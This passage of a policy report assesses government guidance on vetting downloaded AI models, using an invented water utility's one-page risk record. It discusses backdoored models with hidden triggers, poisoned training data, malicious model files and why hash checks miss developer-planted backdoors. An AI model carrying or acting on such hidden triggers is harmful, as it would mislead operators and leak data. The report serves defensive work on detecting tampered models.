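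A water company may find the predictive volume useful sooner, because one of the volume's two planned examples is a model that analyses sensor data to predict equipment failures and create work orders.

### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes that a security programme should achieve, and the Cyber AI Profile applies it to AI. NIST had issued the Profile as a preliminary draft, IR 8596, by 14 January 2026, when workshop participants discussed it alongside the overlays, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026). Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes the Profile as nonbinding and gives 30 January as the deadline for comments.

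The Framework outcome closest to the utility's problem is ID.RA-09. It calls for organisations to assess the authenticity and integrity of hardware and software before acquiring and using them. For a downloaded model, this would mean confirming the source, comparing the hash and verifying any signature. The Framework doesn't prescribe any evidence, but a dated record of these checks would be obvious evidence to show an assessor.

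### Certificates and purchasing rules

The AI Standards Hub promotes EN 304 223 as a baseline that organisations can cite in supplier requirements and procurement, so a buyer can write the standard into a contract today. Certification is harder to arrange because assessors need an agreed method to produce comparable results. TS 104 216 is supposed to provide that method. ETSI does not name a certification scheme in the standard. If a supplier claims that its model is "certified" to EN 304 223, the buyer should ask who assessed it, what method they used and which version they examined.

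NIST's work is also optional for a private company. NIST invites organisations to use "as many – or as few" of the overlays' suggestions as suit them, and its project page mentions no purchasing rule that relies on the overlays.

The Pentagon may be among the first to impose such a rule. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and to enforce it through contracts. That could lead large developers to keep better records for all their customers, but the requirement places no duty on a utility that sells nothing to the military.

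In May, BSI issued a British draft of EN 18282, the separate European standard for the AI Act, as *BS EN 18282 Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026).

### The utility's one-page record

The decision should fit on one page so that the person who signs it will read all of it. The engineers can keep the test results in a separate folder. The utility and the entries below are invented.

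| Entry | What the utility writes |
|---|---|
| Model | Name and version; names of all earlier models it was built on; hashes of the original weights and the compressed copy; compression tool and settings |
| Approved uses | Summaries shown beside the original reports; draft scripts for office computers |
| Uses not approved | Scripts for control equipment; anything that lets the model run commands itself |
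| Reason for choosing it | It missed no urgent faults in 300 old reports; two better-documented models missed four and seven |
| What we checked | Source and hash; file format and template; file scan; published evaluation (one point below the developer's score); 7,200 prompts with names and dates; 500 scripts, before and after compression |
| What we could not check | Where the training data came from; whether anyone at the developer altered the weights; a signature, because the developer does not provide one |
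| What we chose not to check | Hidden triggers, because a specialist's scan cost too much for these uses |
| Remaining risk | A hidden phrase could make the model leave out a fault or write a script that leaks files |
| Controls | One permitted network connection; highlighted fault words; urgent reports go straight to a supervisor; code review; a restricted account for running scripts |
| Risk accepted by | Head of operations, on the security manager's advice, with signature and date |
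| Staff informed | Date, and the address for reporting odd output |
| Stop using the model if | The file's hash changes; the server tries to open a connection; a script contains a command nobody can explain |
| Repeat the vetting before | New weights, a new template or settings, a new use or a new permission |
| Reconsider the decision if | Someone reports a backdoor or poisoned data in this model or an earlier one it was built on; a trigger scan becomes affordable; the developer changes hands or stops issuing fixes |
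| Next review | In 12 months, even if nothing has changed |

The record lists what the utility could not check separately from what it chose not to check, because more money would help only with the second group. It also rules out using the model for control equipment scripts, because the utility did not run a trigger scan. An engineer who wants to use the model for those scripts can see that the utility would have to pay for the scan first.

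The UK Code doesn't specify who should accept the risk. The head of operations is a better choice than the engineer who found the model, because the head of operations would have to answer for a missed repair and has the authority to switch the tool off. The engineer shouldn't accept the risk, having put weeks into the model and probably wanting to use it. If the head of operations doesn't understand an entry, the engineer should rewrite it before anyone signs.

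Someone also has to watch for events that would reopen the decision. The server can detect a changed hash or an unexpected connection, but a staff member has to look for reports of backdoors, including those in the earlier models. The record should name that person, because the developer has no list of who downloaded the model and may be unable to warn the utility.

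## How usable the advice is

The utility's one-page record depends on limits its engineers had to choose themselves, such as no missed urgent faults in 300 old reports. They also had to decide how many scripts to test and which scanner to use. The advice becomes less usable as security teams have to fill more gaps like these.

### Five questions

A team can carry out a recommendation without guesswork if the wording answers five questions: who acts, what they do, which method or tool they use, what result counts as a pass, and what evidence they keep. This test is the report's own, and none of the agencies uses it. In *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) use a similar set of questions (what, when, where, who, how and why) to turn general advice into steps. None of their six questions covers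 what counts as a pass, but their guide has separate steps for setting release criteria and risk thresholds.

In the table, "yes" means a team could act on the answer as written, "partly" means the answer is an example or a general description, and "no" means the team has to supply its own answer. Each row covers only the text of one document, not any companion guide.

| Recommendation | Document | Who acts | What they do | Method or tool | Pass mark | Evidence |
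|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's threat model | 2024 deployment guidance | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Data certification | 2025 data guidance | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| AIBOM | 2026 supply-chain guidance | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Hash check | 2026 supply-chain guidance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-executable format | 2026 supply-chain guidance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
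| Scanner | 2024 deployment guidance | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Re-run evaluations | UK Code | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Adversarial testing | 2024 deployment guidance | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Output monitoring | 2024 deployment guidance | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Written justification | UK Code | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |

All ten recommendations make clear which organisation should act, and nine make clear exactly what it should do. Only two include a usable method, and only the hash check has a clear pass mark.

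The scores for evidence are better, mainly because four of the recommendations are for documents that serve as evidence themselves: a threat model, a certificate, an AIBOM and a written justification. Scanning, re-running evaluations and adversarial testing score worst overall. All three produce results, but the team has to work out what the results mean and which to keep.

A check can score high and still be poor at catching tampering. The hash check gets five yeses, but a model backdoored by its own developer would pass it. Adversarial testing gets the lowest score, although it is one of the few checks on the list that could reveal such a backdoor.

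### Scores a reader might dispute

"Who acts" gets a yes throughout because the agencies identify the kind of organisation, but rarely a person. The NSA and its partners come closest in their 2024 guidance, where they want whoever is accountable for the organisation's cyber security to answer for its AI systems too. Crichton and colleagues match their steps to 19 kinds of team, including finance, marketing and physical security, though at a water utility three or four people might do the work of all 19.

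The hash check gets a "yes" for having a pass mark because the only sensible reading is that the two values must match, although the Australian Cyber Security Centre does not say so explicitly.

It is harder to judge whether the guidance sets a clear pass mark for file formats. The criterion is clear, since a format either can carry executable code or can't. But the centre advises using safe formats "where possible", so an engineer who finds a model only in pickle format doesn't know whether to refuse it.

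Data certification is rated "partly" because a provider could fail the standard "free from known compromised data", but could also pass after barely checking. The AIBOM has a similar weakness. The Australian centre wants it to list training data sources and known limitations, but an entry as short as "web pages; may make mistakes" would arguably be enough.

For output monitoring, the NSA and its partners mention a few warning signs, such as repeated or high-frequency inputs, but don't say what rate should cause concern. These signs suggest that an outsider is probing the model, whereas a single ordinary input, such as a report, could trigger a backdoor.

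The two rows for the UK Code would improve if the scores included Sotiropoulos's implementation guide. His four worked cases would change the score for having a method for written justifications to "yes". There would still be no pass mark, because he does not explain when a justification is too weak to accept.

### Too many documents

Crichton and colleagues find five faults in published AI guidance:

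- There is too much of it.
- The documents overlap and sometimes conflict.
- The language is hard to follow.
- High-level goals come without details of how to meet them.
- One set of advice is supposed to fit every organisation.

The criticism applies to AI guidance in general and does not single out the NSA-led texts or the UK Code. The fourth fault matches the weak scores for methods in the table.

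Their evidence for the first two comes from an earlier study, *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), which collected over 7,000 recommended practices from 52 documents and merged them into 258. CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Harmonizing AI Guidance"* estimates that, without this merged set, an organisation would need seven or more frameworks to cover roughly the same practices. The researchers warn that working through the guidance takes time, money and expertise that many organisations lack.

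The advice on vetting has the same overlap on a smaller scale. A team that read the 2024 deployment guidance, the 2026 supply-chain guidance, the UK Code, EN 304 223 and OWASP's entry would read about hashes in all five. The utility could read less. The UK Code is the best source for who has to do what, the 2026 text for checks on files, and the 2024 text for setting up the server. The utility needs only about a page of the 2025 data guidance, the passages on foundation models.

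CSET's guide is also long. Crichton and colleagues broke the 258 recommendations into 814 pairs of an action and its subject, such as "develop strategy", and grouped these into 232 steps. They added references from a collection of more than 1,200 resources. The guide covers everything from hiring to shutting a system down, so the utility would mostly need the "Acquire" stage, which includes third-party models, contracts and due diligence. The researchers acknowledge that the guide still treats all organisations alike and plan to address this in later work. They stopped collecting resources in late 2025, so the guide doesn't reflect the March 2026 revision of the supply-chain guidance.

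CSET also suggests that organisations use the merged list to prioritise the practices most prominent in the original documents. This is a poor way to rank checks on a model, because the agencies borrow from one another. Checking hashes would rank near the top, and scanning for triggers would probably rank near the bottom because the method is so new.

### Conditional wording

The agencies qualify their advice throughout. In 2024 the NSA and its partners told organisations to examine a list of data sources "when available", use scanners "if and when available" and protect weight storage with hardware measures "as feasible". In 2025 the NSA and its partners advised buyers to "strongly consider" requiring a certificate and to review a developer's security claims "if possible".

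An organisation could therefore follow much of this advice while checking very little. Suppose the developer of the utility's model publishes no data sources, nobody at the utility has approved a scanner, and the managers consider asking for a certificate but decide against it. The utility would have complied with all three recommendations without learning anything about the model.

The agencies had to include the conditions, because nobody can examine a list that doesn't exist. The guidance would be more useful if they also explained what to do when a condition isn't met. In one good example from the 2025 guidance, they advise organisations that can't check open-web data to avoid it. The UK Code similarly requires a written justification for a poorly documented model. A comparable rule for scanners might be that if no approved scanner supports a file's format, the team should either choose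 another format or record the gap and get a manager to accept the risk.

### Missing pass marks

When an organisation updates a model, the NSA and its partners want test results to be "within acceptable limits", but they don't suggest any limits. A single limit for every organisation would make little sense, because a 2% error rate might be tolerable in summaries that staff read alongside the originals but dangerous in scripts that control pumps. The agencies could still have worked through one example to show how to set a limit.

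The UK Code is vague partly because of feedback from the people the government consulted. According to the UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), some respondents thought the draft's four provisions on security testing were too prescriptive, especially without an agreed international framework for red teaming. The government cut them to two: System Operators must test their systems and should use independent testers. It also removed fixed time periods from the principle on staff training.

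After feedback from other respondents, the government required Developers to release cryptographic hashes, which the draft had only recommended, and added a duty to re-run evaluations on released models. The evaluation duty is provision 7.4 in the government's response but 7.3 in the published Code, so its history is easier to trace by searching for the wording than the number.

### No clear order of priority

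A small team also needs to know where to start. The NSA and its partners end their 2024 guidance with a summary of "particularly important" measures, which include reviewing where a model came from, validating it before deployment and enforcing strict access controls. This partly answers the complaint that the guidance sets no priorities, but the measures are broad. Validation alone covers hashes, scanners, adversarial testing and several other tasks. The agencies also use "particularly important" near the beginning to introduce a long series of measures for securing the deployment environment, and in the conclusion they call for comprehensive measures against all relevant kinds of attack.

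The UK Code's division into requirements and recommendations is more helpful, but it doesn't rank them by risk. The Code requires re-running the developer's evaluations and only recommends using independent testers, although a specialist with access to the weights has a better chance of finding a backdoor.

### Duties on buyers who cannot see the training

In their 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partners place the main responsibility for preventing data poisoning on those who train and fine-tune models. They want the builders of foundation models to make "every effort" to filter out malicious data. Yet they wrote the document mainly for organisations that use AI in daily operations. Because the advice is voluntary, developers can ignore it with little consequence, and a conscientious buyer who asks them for assurances may get no reply.

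Sherman recommends that organisations turn to new research on filtering training data and testing how a network behaves, because ordinary security practices don't adequately cover poisoned data or backdoors. This is reasonable advice for a large developer, but he addresses it to "developers, users, maintainers, governors, and securers" of AI, and a user can't filter data that someone else has already used to train a model. His advice to investigate suppliers is more practical for a buyer.

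One remedy would be to make some of the developers' duties compulsory. Some respondents to the British consultation wanted the government to do this immediately, but it chose to focus on an international standard because most respondents supported that plan. The government has separately promised binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It is unclear whether these would include anything a water utility could use, such as a duty to answer questions about training data.

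### How the agencies defend the wording

The Australian Cyber Security Centre writes in the 2026 guidance that organisations should use their own risk assessments to decide which measures to prioritise and how to apply them. This is a good answer to calls for a universal ranking, since a utility should care more about malicious files than about attacks on spam filters, while a bank might reasonably do the opposite. It helps small organisations less, because to assess the risk of a backdoor they need to know how common backdoors are and how well the checks work, which the agencies are better placed to find out.

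The centre also refers security staff to more detailed technical guidance and frameworks, including NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Both are useful for identifying an attack, but engineers probably won't find a pass mark for vetting a model in either.

The 2024 guidance from the NSA and its partners has a similar gap. It labels many measures, including network monitoring, access controls and logs, with the number of a CISA performance goal, where readers can find more detail. The part on validating an AI system, which covers hashes, scanners, adversarial testing and rollback, has no such labels. Readers therefore get more support with ordinary computer security, which they probably know already, than with the model.

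The NSA and its partners say that filtering training data is still an active area of research, so precise methods are "impractical to prescribe". Crichton and colleagues partly support this view, warning that detailed AI advice quickly goes out of date. That is a sound reason not to require a particular filter, but it doesn't explain why the agencies offer no sample wording for a certificate. Such wording could require the provider to describe the filter it used and give the date of its last check.

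The Australian centre concedes that the effectiveness of security tools "can be hard to verify". A water utility is unlikely to find this easier than a national security agency does. The agencies would help more by publishing test results for a few scanners, even if the results were out of date within a year.

### Did the advice become more specific?

The 2024 deployment guidance and the 2026 supply-chain guidance share several signatories. Some of their differences in detail arise because the first is mainly about running an AI system and the second is mainly about acquiring one.

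| Subject | 2024 deployment guidance | 2026 supply-chain guidance | More specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| File formats | No advice on choosing a safe one | Formats that cannot carry code; weights-only loading | 2026 |
| Scanners | Approved scanners for malicious code, if available | Scanners for malicious content and hidden malware, with a warning about reliability | 2026 |
| Backdoors | A brief mention in advice on data sources | A definition, and unusual output as a possible sign | 2026 |
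| Supplier's documents | A threat model; a list of data sources, if available | An AIBOM with data sources and known limitations | 2026, except on threat models |
| First inspection | A secure development zone before use on normal systems | Validation on retrieval; quarantine for outside data only | 2024 |
| Tests of behaviour | After changes and before updates | At the start and periodically, with protected reference data | 2026, slightly |
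| Isolation and logs | Containers, allow lists and a list of what to log | General advice on monitoring inputs and outputs | 2024 |

The advice on model files improved most. In 2024 the agencies mentioned safetensors only to suggest encrypting it. By 2026 they told readers to choose file formats that prevent serialisation attacks, which an engineer can do in minutes. They also dropped the condition that scanners be available.

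The Australian Cyber Security Centre's 2026 text tells organisations to do their own threat modelling and does not repeat the 2024 request for a threat model from the developer. This suits the utility, which has no developer to ask. But a customer with a contract should still use the 2024 wording, because the developer knows about weaknesses that the customer can't see.

The two editions of the supply-chain guidance allow a fairer comparison because they cover the same subject. In March 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre improved its explanations of monitoring and security tools and added the section on performance testing. That section has no sample size, threshold or example, so readers still have to decide what counts as failing.

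A team can get the most specific advice by using the 2026 guidance until it loads the model and the 2024 guidance from then on.

### What the UK consultation found

The British consultation is the best public record of what potential users thought of a set of AI security rules. The UK government received 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Of the 116 respondents who answered the question about the overall plan, 80% supported it.

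Respondents were much less satisfied with the level of detail. Only 45% of 107 respondents thought the draft gave Developers, System Operators and others enough detail to improve security, while 32% thought it did not and 23% didn't know. The government's reply wrongly describes the 45% as "a majority". Even among supporters who added comments, the most common theme was a request for more detail, including guidance on how to carry out the Code.

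The government did not want the Code to be prescriptive, so it left out the sub-provisions that respondents had requested and put the extra detail in the implementation guide. Officials from the science department and the NCSC reviewed each draft. The compromise was sensible because a guide can give examples without turning them into rules, but an organisation needs two documents to understand one requirement.

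Securing the supply chain, the principle most relevant to downloaded models, had the least support of the twelve in the draft, though 83% of respondents backed it. Requests for more guidance were a frequent theme in comments on this principle too. The government called a theme frequent if at least 15% of those commenting on a question raised it, so these requests may have come from a small share of commenters.

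Of the 65 organisations that answered a question on financial and other impacts, 62% expected some. Very few gave figures, so the consultation can't show what vetting a model would cost. Some also doubted that they could find people with the right skills. The government replied that a study it had commissioned found a significant number of British firms offering services that matched parts of the Code. This is encouraging for a utility that can afford to hire one, but the finding doesn't show how many of those firms can examine a model for backdoors.

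These answers all concern a draft, so they show what readers thought of the advice before anyone had tried to follow the final version. The respondents chose to take part, and they included trade bodies that spoke for many members.

### How many organisations check

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 64% of organisations reported having a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all those surveyed, 40% reviewed tools periodically, 24% reviewed them once, and roughly a third had no process.

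The survey had 804 respondents in 92 countries, including senior executives, academics and public-sector security leaders, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*. They reported on their own organisations, and "AI tools" is a broad term. A company that sent a questionnaire to a chatbot supplier could count itself in the 64% without opening a model file, so the figure can't show how many organisations compare hashes, refuse pickle files or test for hidden behaviour. Government guidance also didn't necessarily cause the rise, since news of attacks, pressure from customers and the spread of AI could all have contributed.

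Leaders may also overestimate what their organisations do. Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which half of the leaders said they had a formal AI risk programme, compared with 36% of practitioners. Only 57 leaders took part, so chance could move their figure by about 13 percentage points in either direction, and the two groups may work for different organisations. Still, a programme is unlikely to stop an engineer from downloading a model if the security staff haven't heard of it.

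A more useful survey would ask about particular actions, such as whether organisations that host open-weight models recorded the hash of the last model they installed and could produce the hash if asked. Readers can rate the supply-chain guidance for usefulness and level of technical advice on the Australian centre's web page, but the page doesn't display the ratings.

### Does following the advice catch tampered models?

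There appears to be no published study of how well the advice works when organisations try to follow it. Crichton and colleagues assess how easily organisations can find and carry out AI advice, but do not test whether it works against tampering. The trials of file scanners and of Microsoft's trigger scanner measured individual tools used by researchers. A security team might choose the wrong tool, misread the result or skip the check when busy.

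A government agency could test the guidance directly by giving security teams a mix of clean and tampered models and having only half of the teams use the guidance. The tampered models should include malicious pickle files, altered chat templates and backdoors with secret triggers. Each type should be scored separately, because an overall score could hide a complete failure on one of them. The test needs clean models to count false alarms, because otherwise a team could get a perfect score by rejecting every model.

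Such a trial wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose teams without the guidance caught half of the tampered models and teams with it caught 70%. Each group would need to examine about 93 tampered models to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Ten teams in each group could do this with nine or ten tampered models apiece, though they would need more if some teams were much better than others. Measuring each kind of tampering separately would also take more models. NIST has experience with clean and poisoned models from the TrojAI programme, so it would be a natural choice to run the trial.
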